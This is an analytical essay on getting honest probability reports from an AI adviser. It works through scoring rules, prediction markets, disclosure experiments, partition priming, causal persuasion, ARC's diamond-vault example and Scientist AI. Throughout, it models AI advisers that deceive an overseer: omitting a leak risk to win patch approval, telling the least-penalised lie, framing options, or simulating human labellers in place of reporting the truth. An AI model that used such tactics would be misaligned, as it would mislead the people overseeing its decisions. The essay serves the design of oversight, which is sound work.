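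Merging two cells raises the Brier gain whenever the evidence moves both in the same direction. In the patch example, adding the leak distinction therefore lowers the Brier gain from 0.32 to 0.28. A developer who prefers the Brier score can avoid this problem by always scoring on the finest partition and filling any gaps with the overseer's prior, as *ElicitationGPT* does when a text doesn't mention a point. The coarse patch report then gains only 0.08, compared with 0.28 for the full report.

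If the AI also has a stake γ in approval, it loses that approval by mentioning leaks. Under the raw log score, both parts of its payoff favour the coarse report, and a larger accuracy weight β only strengthens that preference. Under the log-score gain, it includes the leak figure if 0.50β is at least γ, so β must be at least about twice γ. That calculation assumes that the AI won't lie. If it will, the lie that loses the least score is to raise "fixed, no leak" from 0.54 to 0.80 and scale down the other two cells in proportion. This loses only 0.171 nats, because it misstates the AI's belief by less than endorsing a 5 percent leak rate would. To prevent this lie as well, β must be at least about 5.9γ.

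### Fixing the partition in advance

The overseer can remove the AI's choice of distinctions by asking for the probability of "fixed, no leak". The AI then reports 0.54, and she refuses the patch. Two cells are enough for this decision. More generally, two states can share a cell if every action open to the overseer is equally good in both. Once the partition is set, the raw score and the gain create the same incentives, and any strictly proper rule works.

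Other people may need a different division, though. A security team may want to know about leaks from patches that fail as well as from those that work, while a support team may only want to know whether the bug will go away. A partition that serves everyone has four cells, and every further yes-or-no distinction can double the number, so the length of the report also becomes a problem.

A fixed list also gives the AI no reason to mention anything outside it. If the patch deletes old backups and the overseer didn't ask about backups, an honest answer to her question still gets the full score. She could leave the list open and reward the AI with the log-score gain for any distinction it adds, but then it can raise its score with trivia. For example, it could offer to say whether the patch has an even or odd number of lines. The AI knows the answer, and the overseer can only assign each possibility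 a probability of one half, so the distinction adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is more than the leak figure adds. An AI with limited space or limited time to investigate would report whether the line count is even or odd first.

The chain rule splits the score into one part for each question, so the overseer can multiply the part for leaks by 10 and the part for line counts by 0.01. The total remains strictly proper as long as every weight is positive, since each part is still highest when the answer to that question is honest. As with the pump tests, she has to choose the weights in advance, but that is easier than thinking of the distinctions herself.

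She also has to set her baseline before the AI's suggestion influences it. If the AI proposes adding leaks to the list, she may reasonably suspect something is wrong and raise her estimate from 5 percent to 40. The AI then earns nothing for reporting 40 percent, and an AI that foresees this has no reason to mention leaks. Records of earlier patches would give a baseline that the suggestion doesn't affect.

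Finally, someone has to find out whether the patch leaks, even if the overseer refuses it. If she scores only the patches she installs, the AI gets nothing for the full report, which leads to a refusal, and 0.368 for the coarse report, which leads to approval. Running refused patches on a copy of the system with invented customer data would remove this difference.

### Paying a second reporter

Another AI could supply the missing distinction. Frongillo and Waggoner describe prediction markets, in which forecasters arrive one after another and revise a shared forecast. When the outcome is known, each forecaster receives a payment, typically based on a proper scoring rule. In one common version, the payment is the log score of the forecaster's revised forecast minus the log score of the previous forecast.

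In the patch example, the first AI raises the chance of a fix from 0.5 to 0.9. Combined with the overseer's 5 percent leak rate, this gives 0.855, 0.045 and 0.10 for the three cells. A second AI that has also studied the code changes these to 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10.

| Outcome | Probability | First reporter receives | Second reporter receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, no leak | 0.54 | 0.59 | −0.46 |
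| Fixed, leak | 0.36 | 0.59 | 2.08 |
| Not fixed | 0.10 | −1.61 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The second reporter loses a little if the patch works cleanly and gains a lot if it leaks, for an average gain of 0.50 nats. The two reporters' rewards add up to what one AI would have received for the full report, so splitting the job doesn't increase the total reward. If the first AI expects a competent rival to expose the leak risk, leaving it out no longer secures approval, and the first AI might as well report the risk and earn the 0.50 nats itself.

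This depends on the second reporter having the relevant evidence and no stake of its own. A copy of the first AI may have the same preference for approval, in which case it too will mention leaks only if β is at least 2γ. A reporter with the opposite preference may misreport in the other direction. Suppose a patch has a 5 percent leak rate, so that its chance of being good is 0.855, and the second reporter gains γ if the overseer refuses the patch. Reporting slightly under the 0.80 threshold lowers this reporter's expected score by about 0.01 nats, so β would have to be nearly 100 times γ for it to report honestly. Two reporters with opposite biases therefore don't guarantee a good decision, particularly when the true probability is close to the threshold.

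Frongillo and Waggoner point out that winner-take-all contests, which give a prize to whichever reporter turns out to be more accurate, distort the incentive to forecast accurately. A reporter who expects to come second has little to lose by gambling on an extreme forecast. Researchers have designed versions of these contests that encourage honest forecasts, but paying for improvement on the previous forecast avoids the problem. Paying this way doesn't guarantee that the market gathers everything its forecasters know. Frongillo and Waggoner cite work by Kong and Schoenebeck that relates this to whether the forecasters' signals are substitutes, meaning roughly that each is worth less once the others are known.

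### Treating silence as bad news

The overseer could also draw conclusions from what the AI leaves out. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that a seller who can prove a product's quality will reveal it, because buyers will assume the worst if the seller doesn't.

Suppose a seller's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and the seller can either prove the number or stay silent. If everyone stayed silent, buyers would guess 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would do better by revealing their number. Buyers would then take silence to mean 1, 2 or 3, and would guess 2. Sellers with a 3 would now reveal theirs, which would lower the guess to 1.5, so sellers with a 2 would reveal theirs too. Only sellers with a 1 would have no reason to reveal their number. Economists call this process unravelling.

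*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) describes a laboratory test of voluntary disclosure with 324 people, mostly students. In each of 45 rounds, a computer drew a number from 1 to 5 and showed it to a sender, who could report it truthfully or report nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for a closer guess, and the sender earned more for a higher one.

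Senders reported a 4 or 5 more than 90 percent of the time and a 3 more than 80 percent, but they reported a 2 only 44.5 percent of the time. Staying silent was the right choice for a sender with a 2, because receivers who had no feedback guessed about 2.2 or 2.3 on average after silence. In theory, they should have guessed 1. Someone who ignored the meaning of silence would guess 3, so receivers did infer something from it, but they moved less than 40 percent of the way from 3 to 1.

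When Jin and colleagues asked receivers how often senders had reported a 2, the average answers were between 27 and 32 percent, well below the true rates. Playing both roles made little difference, and many people who hid low numbers as senders failed to suspect the same of others. Multiplying the payments by ten didn't significantly reduce the receivers' percentage losses. In a version with numbers from 1 to 10, receivers guessed 3.4 on average when senders stayed silent, but the hidden numbers averaged 2.6.

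Behaviour came close to the theory only when receivers learned the true number after every round. By the last 15 rounds, these receivers had almost stopped guessing too high. A table of how often senders had reported each number, shown after round 45, had no significant effect on guesses in the next five rounds. Some earlier experiments, in which buyers bid against each other for an asset, did find unravelling, so competition between receivers may help.

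An overseer of software patches resembles the receivers without feedback, because a leak may surface months later or never. Suppose she makes the same partial inference, and the AI reports the leak rate for the 700 safe patches but omits it for the 100 dangerous ones. When the rate is missing, she moves 38 percent of the way from 5 to 40 percent and estimates it at about 18 percent. If the chance of a fix is 0.9, she gives "fixed, no leak" a probability of 0.74 and refuses the patch. If the chance is 0.99, she gets 0.81 and approves it, although the AI's own figure would be 0.59.

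Yes-or-no decisions can also prevent unravelling. If the AI omits the leak figures for all 800 patches, the overseer approves them all, so the AI gains nothing by singling out the safe ones. Jin and colleagues avoided this by letting receivers guess in steps of a half, so that every sender above the minimum had something to gain from a higher guess. The overseer can restore the pressure to report by announcing that she will refuse any patch without a leak figure. An AI that wants approvals will then report on the 700 safe patches. The overseer also no longer has to infer anything, which is the step that people in the experiment got wrong.

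Unravelling assumes that the receiver knows the sender has the information. Jin and colleagues mention theoretical work in which sellers avoid testing their products so that nobody can demand the results. Suppose the AI examines only half of 1,600 patches for leaks. It reports on the 700 it finds safe and stays silent about the 100 it finds dangerous and the 800 it hasn't examined. The average leak rate for those 900 is 8.9 percent, which gives "fixed, no leak" a probability of 0.82. Even a perfectly sceptical overseer approves them all, including the 100 the AI knows to be dangerous. If the AI must report a probability for every patch, it can no longer hide the dangerous ones among the unexamined ones by staying silent, because it can still report 5 percent for a patch it hasn't examined. To conceal a danger, it would have to report a false probability, which the score penalises.

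Silence can also be good news. Suppose an AI has no stake in approval, receives the log-score gain, and needs effort worth 0.1 nats to work out a leak figure for its report. The figure earns 0.50 nats for a dangerous patch but only 0.05 for a safe one, where it lowers the overseer's probability of a leak from 5 percent to 0. This AI reports the figure only when a leak is likely, so its silence means that the patch is safe. To interpret silence, the overseer has to know how the AI's accuracy weight compares with its stake in approval. It also isn't practical for her to refuse every patch whose report lacks some detail, because every report omits countless distinctions. She needs a list of the distinctions that matter, and that list can't include variables she has never thought of.

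### When the division changes the judgement

The way an adviser divides the possibilities can change what a person believes, even when the adviser withholds nothing. Tversky and Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Spelling out what a hypothesis includes raises its judged probability, and spelling out the alternative lowers it. People tend to judge death by "traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" more probable than death by accident, though both descriptions cover the same deaths.

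Fox and Clemen's *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* describes a related bias called partition dependence. When people assign probabilities to a list of events, they lean towards giving each event an equal share. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from equal shares and adjust too little for what they know.

In 2003 Fox and Rottenstreich showed that wording alone can suggest a partition. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, yes and no, while asking whether the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven, one for each day. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the original studies with 603 Americans. Each participant saw five probability questions in either the two-way or the many-way wording.

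| Question | Equal share, two-way and many-way | Mean answer, two-way | Mean answer, many-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, one day of seven | 50%, 14% | 31.9% | 26.7% |
| Sports, one possibility of seven | 50%, 14% | 27.7% | 25.1% |
| Business, one stock of thirty | 50%, 3% | 19.8% | 18.0% |
| Weather, five possibilities of seven | 50%, 71% | 56.8% | 66.9% |
| Job offer, one possibility of ten | 50%, 10% | 59.9% | 47.5% |

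Every average moved in the predicted direction. The two weather questions and the job offer question gave clear support, the sports result depended on the statistical test, and the business question gave none. The job offer question is the most relevant to an overseer because participants had real evidence, part of a recommendation letter they read before answering, and the wording still moved their average by 12 points.

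In Ding and Feldman's replication, the bias didn't carry over to choices. In the original study, 23 percent of people took a risky bet under the two-way wording and 11 percent under the many-way wording. The replication found 21 and 24 percent, which is not a significant difference, but unlike the original study, it didn't pay anyone according to their choice. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, with weaker effects than the original. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

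In one simple model, a judged probability is a weighted average of the probability the person's evidence supports and an equal share. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model of this kind to look for ways to reduce the bias. If the evidence is the same under both wordings, the shifts in the table correspond to giving the equal share a weight of between 4 and 47 percent.

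Suppose the overseer's evidence supports a leak rate of 5 percent, and she puts 20 percent weight on an equal split among the listed outcomes. If the form lists only "leak" and "no leak", her estimate of a leak is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50, or 14 percent. With a 0.9 chance of a fix, the probability of "fixed, no leak" is 0.77, and she refuses the patch. If the form lists a leak as one of ten possible results of the patch, her estimate is 6 percent, the probability of "fixed, no leak" is 0.85, and she approves it. An adviser that designs the form can therefore influence her decision without hiding anything or reporting a false number.

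The same bias affects the overseer's baseline for the log-score gain. If her baseline for leaks is 14 percent instead of 5, the AI gains 0.18 nats instead of 0.50 for reporting 40 percent. The adviser therefore shouldn't write the questions that set its baseline.

Careful questionnaire design doesn't seem to be enough to remove the bias. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) still found it, and they propose estimating it with a model and correcting the answers afterwards. Two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that letting people give a range instead of a single number didn't remove it either. *Support Theory* reports that spelling out a description in more detail affected people's judgements less when they estimated frequencies instead of probabilities. An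 overseer might therefore do better to ask how many of the last 100 working patches leaked than to ask for the chance that this patch will.

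## Choosing the concepts in which beliefs are stated

The overseer in the patch example could add leaks to her list because she already knew what a leak was. Every partition divides a state space someone has built from variables, such as whether the bug is fixed and whether data leaks. An AI that supplies the variables can report a probability for every combination of them and still mislead her, because the variable that matters may be missing.

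### True statistics and a false cause

In *Causal Persuasion*, Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026) study a sender who reveals whole variables instead of individual facts. The receiver sees the true joint distribution of the revealed variables, meaning how often each combination of their values occurs. The sender can only choose which variables to reveal and propose a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects.

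In the main example, a business school wants an employee to believe that an MBA raises earnings, although in the true diagram it doesn't. Ability and social skills each make people more likely to take an MBA and more likely to earn well, so MBAs and high earnings are correlated. The school doesn't mention ability or social skills. It builds its advertising around job experience, which raises earnings but is unrelated to who takes an MBA.

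Some invented figures for 400 people show how this works. To keep them simple, there is one hidden cause, talent. Half the people are talented, and half of each group are experienced. Anyone who is talented or experienced earns well, and nobody else does. Of the talented, 80 percent take an MBA, compared with 20 percent of the others. The employee sees only this:

| | People | High earners |
|---|---|---|
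| MBA, experienced | 100 | 100 |
| MBA, inexperienced | 100 | 80 |
| No MBA, experienced | 100 | 100 |
| No MBA, inexperienced | 100 | 20 |

She notices that 90 percent of people with an MBA earn well, compared with 60 percent of those without. She rules out the explanation that high earners are more likely to take an MBA. Experience raises earnings, so experienced people would then have more MBAs, but half of the experienced and half of the inexperienced have one. Among high earners, 80 percent of the inexperienced have an MBA and only 50 percent of the experienced do, which is what she would expect if an MBA and experience each led to high pay separately. She concludes that an MBA raises her chance of high pay by 30 percentage points.

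Burkovskaya and Starkov call the employee a sophisticated receiver, meaning that she accepts a causal claim only if it holds in every diagram that fits the data. A naive receiver accepts any diagram that fits, so a bare correlation is enough to persuade him. The employee's mistake is to consider only diagrams made from the variables she knows about.

An AI could do the same thing with a full report. If it gave her honest probabilities for all eight combinations of MBA, experience and earnings, no other report on that state space would have a higher expected score. The log-score gain doesn't solve this, because it compares the AI's report with her prior, and she has no prior for a variable she has never considered.

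She can protect herself by asking what her chance of high earnings would be if she took the MBA and if she didn't. An honest AI that knows about talent in general, but not whether she has it, will answer 0.75 both times, whereas the table suggested 0.90 and 0.60. As with other forecasts for alternative actions, someone has to randomise some of the decisions to score both answers.

Burkovskaya and Starkov prove that this kind of deception has limits. If high earnings really did lead people to take MBAs, no choice of variables could convince a sophisticated receiver that MBAs lead to high earnings, because at least one diagram that fits the revealed data would keep the true direction. The sender also can't create a link between two statistically unrelated variables. But when two variables are correlated only because of common causes, a sender may be able to make either one look like the cause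 of the other. For example, an admissions lottery affects who takes an MBA but not who earns well. By revealing the lottery instead of experience, an employer could convince the same employee that high earnings lead to MBAs, which is also false.

Proving that a link exists can take very few variables. One is enough if, like experience, it influences the supposed effect and is unrelated to the supposed cause. If the link is real, two independent causes of the supposed cause are also enough, as long as they influence the effect only through it. Refuting a link takes far more variables, because the sender has to reveal every common cause, and there may be many. If the employer tells the employee only about ability, she will find that among equally able people, those with an MBA still earn more, because they also have better social skills. The correlation disappears only once she knows about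 both. An honest adviser may therefore need a much longer report to correct a false belief than a dishonest one needed to create it.

The first sender also has an advantage. Once the employee has accepted the school's story, the employer can't use the lottery to change her mind, because no diagram using only MBAs, earnings, experience and the lottery fits the data. This assumes that she never suspects a missing variable. Burkovskaya and Starkov point out that a receiver who allowed for hidden variables, but only when she needed them to explain the data, would conclude from the misfit that MBAs and earnings share a hidden cause. An overseer can therefore learn something by collecting variables from advisers with opposing interests, even if each reveals only what suits it. But the overseer must allow for hidden variables only when the data require them, since a hidden cause that affects everything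 can explain any data.

### Possibilities the overseer has ruled out

The overseer may also have excluded a possibility that the adviser knows about. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, so ordinary updating won't bring it back. *Persuasion: The Art of Changing Worldviews* (Galperti, 2019) models a receiver who, when she sees evidence she thought impossible, abandons her worldview, adopts a new one and updates it by Bayes' rule. The sender anticipates this and decides whether to surprise her or leave her worldview alone.

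Suppose the overseer at the waterworks has never considered that a pump's electronic controller could fail. Of 50 faulty pumps, 40 have a worn bearing and 10 have a failing controller. An adviser that gains from bearing replacements picks a test that gives the same result for both faults. The overseer becomes certain of a worn bearing in all 50 cases and is wrong in 10. The averaging condition that limited the prosecutor's convictions doesn't protect an overseer who has excluded a state that occurs. A test that revealed an unmistakable electrical fault would change her worldview, but this adviser has no reason to run it.

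A zero in the overseer's prior can also make the log-score gain infinite. If the prior rules out a controller failure and the controller has failed, the prior's log score is minus infinity, so the adviser's gain is infinite for any report that gives this failure a probability above 0. The overseer can fix this by adding a cell for "something else" and giving it a small probability. Suppose she gives it 1 percent and a worn bearing 99 percent, while the adviser believes the figures are 20 and 80. The adviser then expects to gain 0.43 nats by reporting its belief, and the overseer would know from the report to ask what the other fault might be.

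### When nobody can check the answer

A scoring rule needs an outcome that the adviser and the overseer can both identify. For example, an engineer can open a pump and see whether the bearing is worn. But an AI might predict breakdowns using an internal quantity that combines vibration, water chemistry and the supplier's batch number, and matches no fault an engineer could name. The overseer can score the AI's predictions of breakdowns, but this doesn't test the concept behind them, because two models can use quite different concepts and still give the same probability to every observable event. Every scoring rule would then give both models the same score.

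She could use human judgement in place of the missing outcome, but this creates another problem. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates it with a diamond in a vault. An AI operates the vault, and one part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show after each action the AI might take. A thief could swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the cameras, and the images would look the same as if the diamond were safe. The predictor may represent the theft internally, since it has to keep track of events in the vault to make good forecasts, but the human sees only the images.

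ARC asks how to train a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The obvious method is to have people label many cases and reward the reporter for matching the labels. The reporter can match them by translating the information in the predictor's internal state, or by working out what a person would conclude from the images. Both strategies give the same answers whenever the person is right.

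When the person is wrong, the second method scores better against the labels. Suppose people label 1,000 cases in which the camera shows the diamond, and 10 of the diamonds are fakes that they mistake for real ones. A reporter that knows and reports the truth has a squared error of 1 in each of those 10 cases, while a reporter that simulates the person has no error. Strict properness doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees honesty only about the event that determines the score. Here that event is "a person says the diamond is there", and its honest probability is 1.

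The appeal court that was right 90 percent of the time did not cause this problem, because guilty defendants were still more likely than innocent ones to get a guilty verdict. In the vault, a real diamond and a good fake get the same label, so no score based on the labels can make the reporter distinguish them.

Removing the 10 fakes from the training set doesn't solve the problem, because the two methods then score equally well and training could produce either. ARC also considered favouring reporters that need less computation, since translating the predictor's knowledge might take less than simulating a person. But translating could take more if the predictor's concepts are very different from human ones.

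The overseer can sometimes get better labels by opening the vault and testing the stone. If she does this in randomly chosen cases and scores the reporter on the results, the reporter can no longer get the best score by simulating someone who watches the camera. She has no such test for what another person intends, or for a concept that only the AI has.

### When one agent's concepts translate into another's

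De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, tries to translate between two models of the world. The translation is meant for an agent whose goal refers to a model it has since replaced, but it can also be applied to beliefs. In his example, an agent believes that a corridor has four positions, then discovers that it has five. A computer search looks for a mapping in each direction that lets each model predict the other's movements and observations as closely as possible. The best of ten searches matched the ends of the corridor in the old model with the ends in the new one. It translated the middle of the five positions as about a 50 percent chance of each of the two inner positions in the old model.

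This is good enough for an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end, but it loses information about the middle. If the agent is certain it is in the middle position, translating that belief into the four-position model and back reduces the probability of the middle from 1 to 0.28. An overseer who still thought in four positions would receive an equally imprecise report.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to two sets of observations. Each explains the observations using a latent variable, which the agent doesn't observe directly. The latents can be completely different, but each must satisfy a condition called mediation. Once an agent knows its latent's value, one set of observations must give no further information about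 the other.

Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be sure of this, whatever latent Bob uses, exactly when hers also satisfies a second condition, redundancy. Redundancy means that each set of observations alone determines the latent's value. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent.

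Suppose two pumps share a power supply, and the voltage is either normal or low. The meter on each pump shows the voltage and also whether that pump is rattling, which happens at random and independently of everything else. Alice's latent is the voltage. Either meter reveals it, and once she knows it, one meter tells her nothing more about the other. Bob uses a code with four colours:

| Bob's colour | Voltage | Pump A |
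|---|---|---|
| Red | Low | Rattling |
| Orange | Low | Quiet |
| Green | Normal | Rattling |
| Blue | Normal | Quiet |

Alice can translate Bob's code by reading red and orange as "low" and the other two colours as "normal". This must be possible for any code Bob might use. If one of his colours didn't determine whether the voltage was low or normal, the two meters would still agree about the voltage whenever that colour applied, so the colour wouldn't explain the whole connection between the meters.

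Bob's code has no such guarantee. It includes pump A's rattling, which pump B's meter doesn't show and which nobody could recover from Alice's concept of voltage. The proof that redundancy is necessary uses the same idea. Bob can take everything on pump A's meter as his latent, or everything on pump B's, since either accounts for the connection. Alice's latent is a function of each of these only if each meter reveals it by itself.

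#### What approximation does

In practice, the conditions usually hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. In their worked example, Carol tosses a coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then tosses it another 1,000 times. All biases of the coin are equally likely. If Carol knew only the second batch, her average uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first would be 0.058 bits. The theorem implies that someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same question, and a more careful calculation halves this bound.

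These are averages, and most of the uncertainty comes from the only about 6 percent of coins whose chance of heads is within about 0.03 of one half. For those coins, the second batch gives little information about the first.

The exceptions may be the cases an overseer cares about. Suppose the diamond is out on loan half the time, the camera shows when it is away, and 1 percent of the diamonds the camera shows are fakes left by thieves. Seeing the image reduces the average uncertainty about whether the real diamond is there from 1 bit to 0.04 bits. The camera nearly satisfies the redundancy condition, but all of the remaining error is in the cases of theft.

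Useful natural latents don't always exist. An exact one requires that the two sets of observations each determine the same quantity and are independent given that quantity. The temperature of a gas comes close, because any sizeable chunk of the gas gives almost the same reading, and distant chunks are otherwise almost independent.

Talent is far from a natural latent over MBAs and earnings. In the figures for 400 people, uncertainty about whether someone is talented starts at 1 bit. Knowing whether that person has an MBA reduces it only to 0.72 bits, and knowing whether the person earns well reduces it only to 0.69. The employee could therefore explain the correlation without thinking of talent. If she had results from two long series of aptitude tests for each person, talent would be much closer to a natural latent, just as two long batches of tosses each reveal a coin's bias.

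Redundancy could also help with scoring. If an AI proposes an unfamiliar concept whose value can be determined from either of two separate sets of evidence, the overseer can show the AI one set and score its report against the value calculated from the other. She would need to calculate that value in a way the AI can't influence. Even then, the AI might not propose the concept that matters most to her decision. Wentworth and Lorell add that agents who share a natural latent still have to work out which words refer to it. Their theorem also assumes that both agents assign the same probabilities to the observations. People often consult an AI because it predicts better than they do, so the overseer would first have to accept its predictions about those observations.

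### Scientist AI

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the translation problem by having an AI hold its beliefs in human language from the start. The central component of their design, Scientist AI, is a Predictor that estimates the probability that one natural-language statement is true given others. These estimates are meant to match a Bayesian posterior based on a fixed data set. The prior covers a very wide range of causal models and favours those with shorter descriptions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues give formal arguments for the design, but they set requirements for several of the components without saying how to build them.

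#### Separating claims from facts

A language model trained to continue human text learns to reproduce people's mistakes and their attempts to persuade. Scientist AI instead trains on records, each marked as a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations are direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements. Nearly everything else is a communication act, recorded with its source and date. For example, a record that the Flat Earth Society made a certain claim in 2025 is true even though the claim is false.

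A second component, the Explainer, generates statements that might explain each record. If the record contains a claim, the Explainer must include the statement that the claim is true, and the Predictor must assign that statement a probability. This trains the Predictor to judge whether claims are true, even on subjects where the data contain only claims.

Suppose a supplier calls every sound pump sound, but also calls half of the faulty ones sound. With the earlier prior probability of 0.6 that a pump is sound, the supplier's assurance raises the probability to 0.75. The probability that a second supplier with the same habits will also call the pump sound is 0.875. To learn about the pump, the overseer should ask for the probability that it is sound. If she asks for the probability that the second supplier will call it sound, she gets 0.875 instead of 0.75. In ARC's vault, the corresponding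 statements are "the diamond is in the vault" and "someone watching the camera says that the diamond is in the vault".

Even with two different sentences, the Predictor could give them the wrong meanings. For example, it could treat "the diamond is in the vault" as meaning that the diamond appears to be there, which would explain most of what people say about it. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour the ordinary meaning, because a single statement has to explain measurements, paraphrases, translations and claims from many sources. A different meaning would either fit fewer of these or take longer to describe. They call this semantic anchoring and treat it as an assumption that needs testing.

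The assumption is most plausible when the data include cases that separate the two meanings, such as reports from people who opened a vault and found a fake. Without such cases, the Predictor should treat both meanings as possible and be less certain of its answer. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether the Predictor gives the same answer to paraphrases and translations, and whether it distinguishes a claim from the fact that someone made it.

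#### A target for questions without outcomes

Nobody can observe what another person intends, so a scoring rule has no outcome to compare a prediction with. Bengio and colleagues instead define the correct answer as the posterior. The prior and data mathematically determine whether the posterior probability of some intention is below 0.3. The training objective must reach its minimum only when the Predictor matches the posterior on every question, so it works much like a strictly proper score.

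This gives the Predictor a well-defined target, but the exact posterior is usually too hard to compute, so the overseer can't check reports against it. A Predictor that matches the posterior is perfectly honest by this definition, but it could still be mistaken if it has a poor prior or too little data.

#### Training that ignores consequences

During a training run, the data set stays fixed, and the designers must not reward or select any version of the Predictor for what happens when people act on its answers. This rules out training rewards for making events more predictable or for getting the overseer to choose a particular action (the stake γ in the earlier calculations).

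The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. In the bank example, announcing any one of three chances of a run (0.1, 0.6 or 0.9) made that figure correct. The Predictor would estimate the effects of each announcement, and separate code would choose one by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm. Outcomes that people observe after deployment can enter the training data only in a later training run.

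Bengio and colleagues also express this requirement as a symmetry. If future chance events are swapped for others that were equally likely beforehand, and the same swap is applied to the predictor, the training process should treat the swapped predictor as it treated the original. In one example, forecasts influence whether a number moves left or right along a line that is symmetric about 0. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number to +5 from both sides of 0, because any pull towards +5 on one side needs a matching pull towards −5 on the other. But it could steer the number to 0, so the symmetry doesn't rule out every target.

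A Predictor could also end up steering events by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. They expect both quantities to be small, because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors.

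Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's messages. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of them. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. This figure depends on independence, which the theorem doesn't assume, and errors of meaning are unlikely to be independent. A Predictor that has learned the wrong meaning of "harm" could misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either of the quantities in the bound.

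#### Beliefs without words

Scientist AI would help the employee considering an MBA. Its training gives it no reason to mention experience and leave out talent. She could also ask it directly whether an MBA would raise her earnings, and its answer would allow for hidden causes she hadn't thought of.

However, the Predictor can report only beliefs that it can put into statements. Its neural network might contain beliefs that no statement expresses, and these could affect its answers without showing up in the Explainer's output. It might also reach conclusions that never appear in its answers, which wouldn't count as a failure under Bengio and colleagues' definition of a cautious predictor. They acknowledge that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

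They reply that their safety argument doesn't need a full solution, because a hidden belief could cause serious harm only through many coordinated wrong answers about harm, which would raise the training loss. This concerns large-scale harm, but an overseer may need to know everything relevant to one decision. If the Predictor forecasts breakdowns using a quantity that engineers have no word for, it can give the overseer an accurate probability that the pump will fail this winter but can't identify what needs repair.

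## How large a full posterior is and how it could be sent

Suppose the overseer and the adviser have agreed on a list of yes-or-no variables, such as "the bearing is worn". Each extra variable doubles the number of states, so n variables give 2^n states. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the adviser has to send 2^n − 1 of them. For 30 variables, which is a modest description of a waterworks, that is 1,073,741,823 numbers. Reading them at one per second without a break would take about 34 years.

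Measured reading speeds lead to a similar result. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pools 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimates that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* found 252 words a minute for silent reading and 160 for reading aloud. The table below counts each probability as one word and assumes a fixed order of states, so the list needs no labels.

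| Yes-or-no variables | Probabilities to send | Non-stop reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 4 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 73 hours |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 8.6 years |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 8,800 years |

These times are probably too short, because a table of numbers is harder to take in than prose. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people process about 10 bits of information a second in tasks ranging from typing to computer games, and 28 to 45 bits a second when reading English. But English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1 bit, and expert typists slow down sharply when they have to type random characters. Memorising binary digits is closer to the overseer's task, and the record holder memorised 1,467 digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits a second.

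If each probability takes 10 bits, the report on 30 variables takes 34 years at 10 bits a second and nearly 70 at the record holder's rate. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that the 10 bits a second figure is contested, but even at ten times that rate, reading the report would take more than three years. Rounding to two decimal places doesn't help, because the average state has a probability of about one in a billion, so nearly every entry would become 0.00.

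An adviser that knew the true state could report it in 30 yes-or-no answers, which would take three seconds at 10 bits a second. Most of the length of a full posterior comes from describing the adviser's uncertainty.

### Sending only the links between variables

Most variables depend directly on only a few others, so the report can be shorter. If all 30 were independent, 30 probabilities would be enough. A Bayesian network, which allows for some dependence, is a diagram with arrows running into each variable from a few others, called its parents. Anyone who knows the parents' values learns nothing more about the variable from the other variables that come before it in the diagram.

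A variable with three parents needs one probability for each of the eight combinations of their values. If each variable has at most three parents, the report needs at most 30 × 8 = 240 numbers, which the overseer could read in about a minute. (The exact maximum is 223, because the arrows can't form a loop and the earliest variables therefore have fewer possible parents.) The probability of any state is the product of 30 of these numbers, one for each variable.

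But someone has to choose the arrows, and leaving one out means assuming that two things are independent. Suppose the two pumps that share a power supply each have a 1 percent chance of failing this winter, always together. Without an arrow connecting them, the chance of losing both comes out as 0.01 percent in the network. Once the arrows are fixed, an adviser paid by the log score does best by reporting the true probability of each variable given its parents, so the adviser can report every number honestly and still understate the risk of losing both pumps by a factor of 100.

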